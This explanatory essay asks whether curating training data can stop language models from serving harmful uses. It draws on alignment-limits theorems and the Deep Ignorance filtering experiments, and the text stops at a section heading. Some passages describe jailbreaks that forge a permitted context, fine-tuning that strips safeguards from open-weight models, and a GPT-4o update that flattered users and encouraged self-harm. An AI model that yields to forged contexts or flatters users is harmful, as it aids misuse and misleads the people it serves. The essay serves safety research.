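# Whether data curation alone can separate permitted from forbidden uses of a language model

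## Training data, requests and the two kinds of use

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting how a given text will continue. Developers train it on an enormous sample of human writing, much of it from the internet. That sample includes a good deal of material that could help someone do harm, including accounts of poisons, working malware, methods of fraud, and abuse. Much of this material also has legitimate uses. Toxicologists teach from it, manufacturers print parts of it on packaging, and content moderators need to recognise it to remove it. Data curation means choosing and altering the training text. Developers already curate for quality, copyright and privacy, and some researchers hope that curation can also determine which uses of harmful material a model will serve. They disagree about whether it can do this without further training or outside checks.

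Even ordinary information can have both permitted and forbidden uses. Household bleach reacts with ammonia to produce toxic gases called chloramines. The Washington State Department of Health's *Dangers of Mixing Bleach with Cleaners* lists symptoms of exposure ranging from coughing and watery eyes to pneumonia and fluid in the lungs. A permitted use is one where the developer wants the model to supply the information, such as telling someone who is about to scrub a bathroom. If a person asks about the same reaction in the hope of injuring a flatmate, that is a forbidden use.

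### What next-token prediction teaches

Software first cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplied together, these give the probability of a whole text:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

At each position, training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to lower −log P(actual next token | tokens before it), where the vertical bar means "given". The average of this quantity over the corpus is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows each context in the text. The formula has no term for truth, harm or permission, so anything the model learns about them comes from patterns in the text.

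Suppose a training corpus contains 1,000 passages that open with the words "If you mix bleach with ammonia". In 900 of them, from labels and health pages, a warning about toxic gas follows. In the other 100, from a careless cleaning forum, the writer promises a brighter sink. Given only the opening words, a model that fitted this corpus perfectly would continue with the warning nine times in ten. If the forum's page header came first, it would promise the brighter sink every time. The example shows only what the training objective rewards. Real models generalise across similar contexts and do not keep a tally, so experiments are needed to find out how tightly they tie a statement to its surroundings. The example also hints at a difficulty, because whoever types the prompt writes the context, including any header. The formal argument against curation starts from that fact.

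### From corpus to chatbot

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides development into six stages: data collection and curation, pre-training, post-training, system integration, deployment, and post-deployment monitoring. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across the whole corpus. This produces a base model, which continues documents but has not been specifically trained to answer requests. Post-training teaches the model how to respond, either by showing it good answers (supervised fine-tuning) or by scoring the answers it gives (reinforcement learning and related methods). System integration then combines the model with other software, which may include a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers.

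| Stage | What the developer does | Methods that act there |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Collects, cleans and alters text | Data curation |
| Pretraining | Runs next-token prediction on the result | Curation takes effect; some filters act on single tokens |
| After pretraining | Trains on demonstrations and scores | Refusal training; unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model |
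| Integration and deployment | Builds a product around the model | Output-level methods: classifiers on requests and answers, rules about who may ask |

The last row depends on the developer keeping control of the model. If the developer releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, users can run it without the classifiers and train it further. The only safeguards included in the download are those that come from what training put into the parameters or kept out of them.

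The stages of training differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step of training a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion selected tokens and a shorter stage for long documents. For the larger model, these three stages took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, and everything after them took about nine days. A developer who wants to undo a pretraining filter therefore has to repeat the largest part of training or patch the gap with later training, while a rule in an output classifier can be changed without retraining the model.

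In practice developers combine the methods. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter that removed sexual content and sensitive personal data from the pretraining corpus. The developers also used demonstrations and reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of the pretrained model on their safety principles, then used that copy as one of two teachers for the final model. The question about curation alone is therefore how much filtering could achieve without the later training.

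### The four operations of data curation

Curation changes the training text but not the objective, which is still next-token prediction. It consists of four operations, and the invented bleach corpus shows how each affects the probabilities.

If the developer removes the 100 forum posts, the warning always follows in the remaining corpus. To keep the model ignorant of the reaction altogether, the developer would have to remove all 1,000 passages, including the warnings. Rewriting each forum post to explain why the advice is dangerous also ensures that the warning always follows, without losing any passages. Labelling keeps the posts as they are and puts a marker in front of each. The model learns to give the bad advice after the marker and the warning without it, and the developer leaves the marker out of prompts at deployment. Adding 1,000 new warnings dilutes the forum posts, so the warning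 follows in 1,900 of 2,000 cases, or 95%.

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues used all four in one pipeline. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and filtered on the scores. They had a language model rewrite harmful pages as lectures, podcasts and conversations, producing more than 100 billion tokens. For example, the model turned an online gallery page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching into a parent's explanation to a child. They also inserted a tag into passages that remained potentially unsafe and added articles of moral instruction.

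Curation can remove individual tokens rather than whole pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge, a proxy for a dangerous subject, out of a model while preserving its knowledge of biology. In one version they replaced medical tokens with a placeholder. In the other they left those tokens in the model's input but excluded them from the loss, so the model was not trained to predict them. The second version is removal only in a loose sense, since the text stays in place, but it still counts as curation because the objective on every remaining token is the usual one.

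Curation can also happen after pretraining. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) took a finished base model and continued its training, using standard next-token prediction, on synthetic documents meant to instil compassion for animals. This is curation by adding data, though it aims to change the model's behaviour. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews several such experiments and reports mixed evidence on whether the effects last. In some experiments they survived reinforcement learning, and in others they tended to disappear after the model was trained in reasoning.

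### Where refusal demonstrations belong

The training objective does not cleanly separate data curation from behavioural training. A refusal demonstration is a request paired with an answer that declines it, and developers collect, rewrite and balance these pairs much as they would other text. *Command A* (2025), the report on a model from the company Cohere, describes safety data of this sort, some of it reworded by a language model. The team balanced it with legitimate requests and helpful answers so that the model would not refuse too readily. Supervised fine-tuning normally uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, so the objective alone does not distinguish a refusal demonstration from any other curated document.

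The line between data curation and behavioural training is better drawn by what the data contain. A refusal demonstration records someone's decision that a request should not be answered and trains the model directly to follow that decision, so it counts as behavioural training. A filtered or annotated web page contains no such decision about requests, and the model has to infer from documents how to respond to a person who asks.

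If demonstrations of refusal counted as curation, curation would cover a large part of ordinary safety training, and the claim that it can teach a model to turn some requests down would be true almost by definition. The open question would be whether demonstrations suffice without scored answers. The known weaknesses of refusal training, such as how easily further training can undo it, would also be weaknesses of curation.

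Some data count as both curation and training on demonstrations, however the two are defined. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data into midtraining. Maini and colleagues turned the most harmful web texts into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains why, then added these to the pretraining corpus under the name RefuseWeb. This is curation in its timing and training objective, but its content is refusal training, so any gain from their full pipeline is only partial evidence of what curation can do without demonstrations.

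### Use, mention and a bottle of bleach

Philosophers of language have long distinguished using words from mentioning them. In the standard example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005), "Jim went to Paris" uses the name to talk about a man, while "'Jim' has three letters" mentions the name to talk about the word itself. More broadly, to use words is to assert them or act on them, and to mention them is to quote, describe or classify them. According to the entry, there is no uncontroversial way to make the line exact. A writer can also do both at once. When a newspaper reports that a court found a law's wording "makes no sense", the reporter quotes the court's words and also uses them to complete the sentence.

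Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, applied the use-mention distinction to harmful language. Someone who calls a vaccine dangerous uses the claim, while someone who repeats it to rebut it mentions it. Journalists, teachers, lawyers and people giving testimony have to mention harmful words for honest purposes. Online, they often omit quotation marks, so readers must infer the mention from the rest of the post. The language models in the study often failed to do this.

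The bleach fact appears on both sides of this line. A label for Clorox bleach, in the US Environmental Protection Agency's *PRIA Label and CSF Amendment* (2025), warns buyers not to mix the product with acids or anything containing ammonia: "To do so will release hazardous irritating gases." The EPA accepted that wording. The label asserts the fact outright, so this is use in the philosophers' sense.

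A moderator may see one post that recommends mixing bleach with ammonia for a stubborn stain and another that repeats the recommendation to warn people against it. The moderator has to flag the first and pass the second. Classifying other people's words is mention, but the moderator still needs to know that the mixture releases toxic gas, because otherwise the first post looks like a cleaning tip.

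A person might tell a chatbot about a flatmate they hate and then ask which cleaners to combine. A truthful answer could repeat the warning on a cleaner's label word for word.

So the distinction between use and mention does not match the one between forbidden and permitted. The label uses the words for a purpose everyone approves of, and the angry flatmate could get everything needed by asking the chatbot to recite the label, which is a mention. The sentence and its setting determine whether words are used or mentioned, but whether a use is permitted depends on what someone will do with the answer, which the text may not show. Mention is still a helpful, though inconclusive, clue because people who quote harmful language often do so to oppose or study it.

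Anthropic raises nearly the same case in the constitution it published in January 2026 to guide its Claude models. It writes that someone who asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix could use the answer to make dangerous compounds, but that the answer also matters for safety. It adds that Claude typically cannot verify who is asking.

Omitting the reaction between ammonia and bleach from training data can also cause harm. In 2023 the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave ran a chatbot that suggested recipes for leftover ingredients. A user named Hehir entered ammonia and bleach, and the bot returned a recipe for an "aromatic water mix", as Newshub reported in *Pak'nSave's AI meal bot suggests recipes for toxic gas and poisonous meals* (2023). Hehir was testing the bot and came to no harm. The chain retired it in March 2025, according to PAK'nSAVE's *Savey Meal-bot* (2023). The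 bot gave no warning, either because the underlying model lacked the fact or because it failed to apply it. A filter that removed every mention of the reaction would make that failure more likely.

### Facts, skills and tendencies

"Harmful material" covers at least three things that a developer may want to withhold, and curation may work for one and fail for another.

A fact such as the bleach reaction can be stated in one sentence and may appear in thousands of places, including labels, health pages and forums, so a filter has to catch nearly all of them. Even then, a model that knows enough general chemistry might infer the fact, and a user can supply it in the prompt.

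A skill is the ability to do something, such as diagnose an illness or plan a synthesis. No single document contains a skill, but a model can begin to learn one from scraps of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from occasional short runs of French in them. This is part of their case for filtering single tokens, because a filter that judges whole documents must either miss such scraps or throw out a great deal of harmless text around them.

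A tendency, such as using abusive language, is something the model does by default. The moderator's assistant needs knowledge of the slurs without a tendency to use them. For tendencies, the mix of the training text may matter more than the presence of any one item. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for instance, added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, some of them fiction, and the rate of misaligned answers changed.

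Some evidence already suggests that the cases differ. Rathi and Radford summarise earlier studies of toxicity, which found that models pretrained on less toxic text were harder to train to respond properly to toxic requests. In their own experiments, however, refusal training on medical questions worked better on models pretrained without medical text than on an unfiltered model.

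## The argument that curation cannot separate the uses

Filtering a corpus does not control what users later ask the model to do. Jeff Wu's *Filtering vs finetuning* (2021), a short blog post about training a language model to oppose racism, makes this early objection to filtering. Even if a developer removes racist documents from the corpus, a user can still ask the model for an essay defending an overtly racist thesis. The corpus still contains many essays, and perhaps statements that resemble the thesis, so the quality of the result depends on how well the model generalises from them.

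Wu preferred to keep the racist text in pretraining, for the knowledge it supplies, and then use fine-tuning to teach the behaviour, for instance by training the model to argue against the thesis when someone asks for the essay. Wu conceded that this is harder, because someone has to produce good training examples and decide what the model should do. A cautious filter lets the developer postpone much of that decision. Wu counted this against filtering, because the behaviour the developer wants may hardly appear in the corpus and people may disagree about what it should be. Wu compared the choice, in an admittedly very imperfect analogy, to raising an anti-racist child, which parents should do by teaching the child about racism and how to combat it rather than by avoiding the subject.

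Wu also predicted that filtering would work less well as models improve, because a better model can infer the intent behind a racist essay without training on anything like it. Wu expected fine-tuning to work better, because a better model needs fewer examples to learn the intended values. Wu presented this as a view about principle, claimed no strong opinion on what developers should do in 2021, and agreed that pretraining data clearly needed improvement. Wu also disclosed working on fine-tuning professionally.

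The forecast has done badly so far for knowledge. When Rathi and Radford filtered out medical tokens, the filter became more effective as they trained with more compute. An unfiltered model matched their largest filtered model, at 1.8 billion parameters, on medicine with only about one seven-thousandth of the compute. But medicine is full of facts that a model cannot work out from the rest of the corpus, whereas Wu's user supplies the thesis and needs the model only to write competently. Later work supports Wu on that narrower point. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* summarises experiments in which filtering out documents about biological risks did not stop models from using harmful knowledge supplied in the prompt.

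### A context that anyone can type

Wu's user openly asks for something the filter was meant to prevent. A different problem arises when the developer deliberately keeps the harmful material because it has a permitted use, and tries to make sure it appears only in acceptable contexts.

Let x be such a text, for example the sentence stating that bleach and ammonia release a toxic gas. The developer edits the corpus until x appears only after safety contexts, s, such as the opening of a warning label or a toxicology lecture. Next-token prediction then gives the model a high P(x | s), which the developer accepts because producing x after s is the permitted use. But someone with a forbidden purpose can type the opening of a warning label and let the model finish it. The model's probabilities depend on the string it receives, not on who typed it, so anyone who can imitate a permitted context can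 get x.

To illustrate the size of the problem, suppose P(x | s) is 0.6 and the probability of x after an openly hostile request is 0.01, a sixtyfold difference. In n independent tries, each succeeding with probability p, the chance of getting x at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| What the requester types | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| An openly hostile request (p = 0.01) | 1% | 10% | 63% |
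| The opening of a warning label (p = 0.6) | 60% | 99.99% | practically certain |

A hundred hostile requests yield x about 63% of the time, provided the requester can recognise it among the answers. A single forged label is as likely to yield x as about 91 hostile requests. If the developer improved the curation until a hostile request succeeded only once in ten thousand tries, a hundred such requests would yield x about 1% of the time. The forged label would still work 60% of the time, because the improved curation leaves P(x | s) unchanged. The developer cannot lower P(x | s) without damaging the permitted use.

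### What the developer can do with x

The developer has three options: leave x out of the corpus, include it after contexts that users can write, or include it only after contexts containing something that users cannot write.

The developer can omit x, but the model then loses the permitted uses too, including the moderator's and the label's. For some subjects, a developer may accept that loss for the sake of the safeguard.

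If the developer includes x in contexts that anyone can write, forgery works as above.

The remaining option is to use training data that tie x to a marker, such as a special token. The product's software strips the token from whatever users type and can insert it when a request comes from, for example, a poison-control centre's account. Separating permitted from forbidden uses then depends on access control as well as data, because someone has to decide which accounts receive the marker. With an open-weight model nobody can make that decision, because anyone who downloads the model also gets the token.

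### Whether both uses need the same text

The argument assumes that the permitted and forbidden uses call for the same output. In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that phishing emails are just regular emails. A typical one mentions an urgent deadline and asks the recipient to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never receives, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all, including marketing emails. Similarly, a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. In these cases, no choice of training text could remove the forbidden output and keep the permitted one, because they are the same.

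Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, including sexual abuse material involving children, which is bad however it is used, so there is no permitted use to separate from the forbidden ones. They originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception but withdrew it because a model cannot know whether the person shown agreed. They added that refusing to produce any nudes would still be a worthwhile tradeoff, while refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify. A developer who cannot separate the uses can therefore still consider how valuable the permitted one is.

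Permitted and forbidden uses sometimes need different amounts of detail. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) concludes that it is probably fine to tell people which household chemicals to keep apart and why, but recommends more hesitation when someone asks for detailed step-by-step instructions. A curator can likewise keep warnings and remove procedures, so the argument fails for material where the uses differ in this way. It holds for bleach and ammonia because the warning already contains most of what an attacker would want.

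*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) treats a text's harm as depending only on the text, so the same disinformation is equally harmful whoever asked for it. If that were true of all text, no sentence could have both a permitted and a forbidden use. The paper contrasts text with the actions of AI agents, such as deletions and payments. It holds that the safety of an action depends on how much authority the user actually granted, which cannot be determined from the output. The bleach warning is text, but it fits the paper's account of actions better because its harm depends on what the reader plans to do.

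### Whether requesters can forge the context

Imitating a label or a lecture takes little skill. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes attackers who begin with a question for a cybersecurity course and narrow it over several turns until the model supplies a working exploit. Others ask for the same material as dialogue in a thriller. These attackers are trying to get past refusal training, but they do it by imitating a permitted setting.

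Forging a context takes more work as the context gets longer. If x had only ever followed forty pages of a toxicology textbook, the requester might have to paste in something close to those forty pages. That is inconvenient but possible, since textbooks are on sale. On a hosted service, the company running the product writes the instructions that come before the conversation, so users can't forge that part of the context, but this protection again comes from controlling access.

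Requesters need to forge a context only if the model ties x closely to the contexts in which x appeared. If the tie is loose, they can get x without imitating anything.

### Whether the request reveals intent

Some users reveal a harmful purpose in their request. In one of Anthropic's examples, a model should tell a user how to whittle a knife, but not if the user says they want it to kill their sister. Because the two requests are worded differently, training text could in principle teach a model to continue them differently. This would stop users who reveal their plans, whether openly or through carelessness.

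Refusing people who state a harmful motive would not stop anyone who leaves the motive out. Suppose 1,000 people ask which household chemicals are dangerous together, ten of them mean harm, and four of those ten admit it. A model can refuse the four, but the other six have typed the same words as the 990 harmless askers, so it has to treat all 996 alike. As Anthropic notes, even an unverified explanation can make a benign or malicious reading more likely, and a person who lies to get help takes on part of the responsibility for what follows. But a determined requester can write whichever explanation works.

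Intent may be clearer over a longer period. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that an analyst reviewing hundreds of queries from one account has much more information than a model judging each query as it arrives, and may even be able to compare the queries with an attack that has since taken place. This kind of review is an output-level method, and no change to the training corpus can provide it.

### Whether the argument proves too much

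A refusal-trained model also receives only text. A requester can forge a safety context for it just as easily as for a model trained on curated documents, and neither model can see motives that people keep to themselves. If forgery shows that curation cannot separate the uses, it seems to show the same about refusal training, so the argument gives no reason to prefer either method.

Several formal results strengthen this objection. Dutt and colleagues describe ordinary post-training as "support-preserving", meaning that it makes harmful outputs rarer but doesn't reduce their probability to zero. They also put filters around a range of current models and increased the number of queries each filter could make before choosing an answer. The rate of harmful answers fell and then levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter. However, they identified harm mainly by keywords, which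 cannot reliably distinguish use from mention, so some of the remaining answers counted as harmful may be harmless.

Checks outside the model also have limits. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some language models no efficient prompt filter can work, because attackers can easily construct harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from benign ones. The proof does not establish whether any product in use is such a model. *LLM Censorship* (2023) argues that judging outputs by their meaning is impossible in general, and that a user can request several permissible pieces and assemble the forbidden answer from them. It concludes that developers should treat the matter as a computer security problem, since better machine learning will not solve it. Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026), in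 *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, showed that identifying a safe language is impossible in an idealised setting where a learner receives an unending stream of examples.

One can grant most of the objection, since no method that works only from the text of a request can treat two identical requests differently. But behavioural training does let the developer choose the answer that everyone who sends that text will get.

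Next-token prediction sets P(x | s) by how often writers put x after s. A toxicology textbook states a lethal dose because its readers are students. The developer's users include students but also people who type the textbook's opening for other purposes, and the corpus contains little information about how many there are of each. Anthropic recommends imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message and choosing the response as a policy for all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that the model should decline even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to do harm, while others are acceptable even if most senders mean ill, because the possible harm is small.

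Behavioural training can separate permitted from forbidden uses of a piece of information x. It can make the model less likely to state x in reply to a request, while keeping the knowledge available for a moderator who needs a post classified. Curation could lower P(x | s), the probability of x given a context s, by removing x from such contexts in the training data, but doing this for every context users can write amounts to omitting x. Curation could also add documents in which an assistant declines the request, but those are refusal demonstrations and count as behavioural training.

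The objection therefore narrows the argument without defeating it. Forgery limits every method that relies on the words of the request, but curation has a further weakness, because the habits of other writers set its policy. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a May 2024 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, fits this narrower version. It concludes that some safety measures make sense inside the model and others in the system around it, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful.

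### A theorem about prompts

The best-known formal relative of the argument comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The number α is the weight of the bad component before anyone has typed anything. The components can correspond to different sources of training text. A scoring function rates every sentence from −1 to +1 on some behaviour, such as politeness, and a model's behaviour is its average score. After a prompt s, Bayes' rule gives the bad component a new weight:

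αP₋(s) / (αP₋(s) + (1 − α)P₊(s))

In the invented bleach corpus, the careless cleaning forum is the bad component and α is 0.1. The forum's page header never appears on labels or health pages, so P₊(s) is zero. A prompt that opens with the header therefore raises the forum's weight from 0.1 to 1.

An attacker can manage without such a perfect giveaway. Suppose the prompt consists of sentences that are each about e^β times likelier under P₋ than under P₊. Every added sentence then multiplies the odds in favour of the bad component by about e^β, and this growth eventually overcomes any fixed α above zero. Wolf and colleagues proved that some prompt with a length, in sentences, of

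(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

brings the model's average score below γ + ε. Here γ is a negative number that the bad component's average score never exceeds, and ε is a margin as small as the attacker likes.

Wolf and colleagues' experiments on the Llama family of open models suggest values of 18 to 30 for log 1/α and 5 to 20 for β. With log 1/α at 18, β at 5 and ε at 0.1, the formula gives 4.3, so a five-sentence prompt is enough, even though the bad component starts with a weight of only about one in 66 million. Making that component a thousand times rarer adds 1.4 sentences. If the theorem's assumptions hold, diluting bad text or filtering out most of it gives a developer little protection against someone who deliberately writes prompts to elicit bad behavior.

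To test the mechanism, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, which had already been through behavioural training, to display the negative side of the trait agreeableness. This copy stood in for P₋. They sampled sentences from it and fed them to the original model, whose behaviour turned negative after a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicted. Placing an instruction to behave well before the prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. The same experiment on the pretrained model gave a β about five times smaller. They conjecture that behavioural training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier for a prompt to single out.

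The theorem requires stronger assumptions than its usual one-line summary suggests. The paper's abstract refers to any behaviour with a finite probability, but the proof requires a component of the model that behaves badly on average after every possible prompt and remains distinguishable from the rest of the model however long the text becomes. A 1% chance of producing a given output does not establish that such a component exists. The guarantee covers only the next sentence, so it does not extend to a long, accurate plan. The theorem also assumes that the model's internal workings stay fixed during use. A follow-up paper, *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024), dropped that assumption and allowed the developer to add vectors to the model's internal representations during use. If these vectors cleanly separate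 good answers from bad ones, making them large enough guarantees good behaviour against any prompt, but the model becomes less helpful as they grow.

More fundamentally, the theorem suits tendencies such as abusive language better than facts with two uses, because its scoring function gives each sentence one fixed score. The bleach warning must therefore count as good for everyone or bad for everyone. The forgeable-context argument does not depend on a bad component, since the requester imitates a context that the developer approves of.

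Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, come closer to that argument. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as a tutorial on making a cake, and a query, the words around it that ask for an expansion. They assume that the concept alone fixes which answers are possible and that the query only changes how likely each one is. They then prove that a model which fits its training corpus well will reproduce the harmful material in it, even when the user asks directly. The proof bounds the error on harmful prompts by dividing the model's overall error by their share of the corpus, so the bound weakens as those prompts become rarer. With an overall error of 0.02 and a share of 10%, the error on harmful prompts is at most 0.2. With a share of 1% the bound is 2, which is no constraint because this measure of error cannot exceed 1. The assumption about concepts also rules out an effect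 that curators hope to achieve, in which framing makes an answer possible after a warning and impossible elsewhere.

Both theorems concern material that remains in the model after training. Wolf and colleagues require α to be greater than zero, and their conclusion applies to methods that weaken a behaviour without removing it. They therefore leave open what a developer could achieve by keeping the material out of the training data from the start.

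## The case for leaving the material out

If a text never appears in the training corpus, and the model cannot work it out from the rest, then no context makes it likely unless the context itself supplies the information. Someone who forges only the opening of a warning label will get some other continuation. Supporters of filtering start from this point, and *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that releases open models, applies it to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to help anyone with a subject it knows nothing about, such as how to make a bomb.

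The argument is strongest for open-weight models, which users can run without outside classifiers and train further. The developer cannot see who is using the model or ban an abusive account. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

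A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

Refusal training remains in a downloaded model, but a little further training usually removes it. Restoring knowledge left out of the training data takes more effort. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, calls stringent filtering one of the most promising safeguards for open models, although the effect did not always survive retraining in the institute's own tests. The paper adds that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's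 weights.

Developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of prose, already favour this safeguard. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives two examples. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and the developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins.

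### The Deep Ignorance pipeline

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind EleutherAI's post, reports the most detailed public test on language models. The team wanted a model that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons but was otherwise normal. They targeted "proxy" knowledge, meaning facts about virology and laboratory methods that are fairly harmless in themselves but that someone working towards a weapon would need. The WMDP benchmark project had already collected 24,453 papers containing such knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology, which gave the team examples of what to remove and what to keep.

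The pipeline begins with a blocklist. The team used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to extract technical terms from 15,231 of the proxy papers and then to evaluate each term again on its own. They kept a term only if proxy papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in the two collections. This left 6,178 terms, including "filoviruses" and "phage library". Any document containing at least two of them goes on to the next stage, and the rest stay in the corpus. Looking up strings takes so little compute that it needs no specialised processors, and this step cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents.

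The second stage is a classifier built on ModernBERT, a small language model suited to sorting text. The team trained it on 198,184 labelled documents. Most of the original examples were scientific papers, so the team had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and news articles, which also appear on the web. The classifier scores a long document in chunks, and the pipeline discards the document if any chunk scores above 0.0105, a probability of about 1%. In a variant with a threshold of 0.5, the pipeline removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents.

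O'Brien and colleagues then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens came from general web text. The last 50 billion, used in an "annealing" (or midtraining) stage, included more scientific and instructional material.

For both of the paper's main filtered models, the team dropped every pretraining document that the blocklist flagged, without using the ModernBERT classifier to check them. This removed 8.42% of about 410 million documents, or roughly 35 million. The models differ only in the annealing stage. For the "strong filter", the team again used only the blocklist, which removed 9.36% of the annealing documents. For the "weak filter", it also used the classifier to check the flagged documents, which reduced the share removed to 4.96%. Both models saw some of their remaining text more than once so that they trained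 on as many tokens as the unfiltered model.

Running both stages on the whole corpus would have increased training computation by 0.83%, and the weak filter increased it by 0.61%. About half of the 0.83% was for generating synthetic examples for the classifier, which a developer has to do only once.

The filters removed a lot of harmless text. On a labelled test set, the blocklist caught 98% of the proxy documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were proxy documents. Even with the classifier's review, the weak filter discarded a Wikipedia page about a college basketball tournament cut short by Covid-19, a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave, and a programmer's question about protecting C# code. The team chose to over-filter and did not measure the error rate on the real corpus. Losing around a tenth of the data had little effect on most benchmarks, so EleutherAI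 concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

### What the filtered models knew

WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the benchmark, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Random guessing scores 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues showed three other language models the answer options without the questions, and the models got between 50% and 55% right. The team therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three models got right, leaving 868.

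The researchers also used a cloze version, in which the model is given the question but not the options. They calculate the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers, adjust for length, and count the most probable one as its choice. The model cannot compare the options, so it cannot answer by elimination. This version has 1,076 questions because it omits those that make no sense without the list, such as those with "all of the above" as an option.

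| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio without guessable questions | 42.97% | 33.99% | 35.37% |
| WMDP-Bio, cloze version | 36.34% | 26.77% | 24.44% |
| MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 44.92% | 44.82% | 43.21% |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.05% | 57.88% | 55.53% |

Both filtered models scored close to chance on the cloze version. On the multiple-choice version, the weak filter only halved the unfiltered model's margin above chance, from 18 points to 9. Some of the remaining margin may come from hints in the wording, since the weak-filter model still scored 57% on the questions the team had set aside as guessable.

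The filtered models might also have done badly because the filter removed exam-style text, leaving them unfamiliar with the format. To check, the team trained the unfiltered and weak-filter models further on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on WMDP-Bio, so the gap between them hardly changed.

Filtering did little harm to general knowledge. The weak filter lowered the MMLU score by 0.1 points and the strong filter lowered it by 1.7. The weak-filter model had a higher general average, but nearly all of the gain came from a single test of predicting a passage's last word, so it is not good evidence that filtering improves a model.

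The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions and filtering slightly better on the cloze version, so filtering had no clear advantage against someone who only asks questions. But when the team retrained the models, the retraining undid circuit breaking much sooner than it undid filtering.

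The experiment leaves open how well the same filter would work on a model that learns more from each document, because the models tested were not strong. The team stopped scaling up once the unfiltered model had passed 50% on the full benchmark. On the 868 harder questions, that model scored 43%, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a widely used open model of similar size, scored 65%. WMDP-Bio tests recall of facts, but someone trying to build a weapon would also need practical skills.

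### Adding false documents

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether false beliefs would be a better safeguard than ignorance. An earlier Anthropic experiment had changed a model's beliefs by training it on synthetic documents, so the team tried the same approach with biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP proxy papers in two ways. The mild version changed names, numbers and technical terms so that a non-expert would notice nothing odd. The drastic version replaced the content with misplaced school biology, for example describing the anthrax bacterium as "a nuclear, cellular, acidic, mitochondrial virus". They mixed these documents into the annealing stage of training for models whose data they had already filtered.

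The false documents did not help. They seemed to slow relearning slightly when the team later retrained the models on real papers, but only on the multiple-choice test. On other measures, they often raised the models' scores on dangerous biology. This surprised the team, since training on false statements should not teach a model true ones. The team suspects that text that sounded biological made the models better at exploiting hints in the questions. The team also rewrote each paper separately, so the falsehoods were inconsistent across documents, and the models probably never learned a consistent set of false claims.

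The result doesn't rule out that a more careful attempt with consistent documents might work. But if it did, a student or a doctor who asked an honest question would get a confident wrong answer.

### Anthropic's filter and the 33% figure

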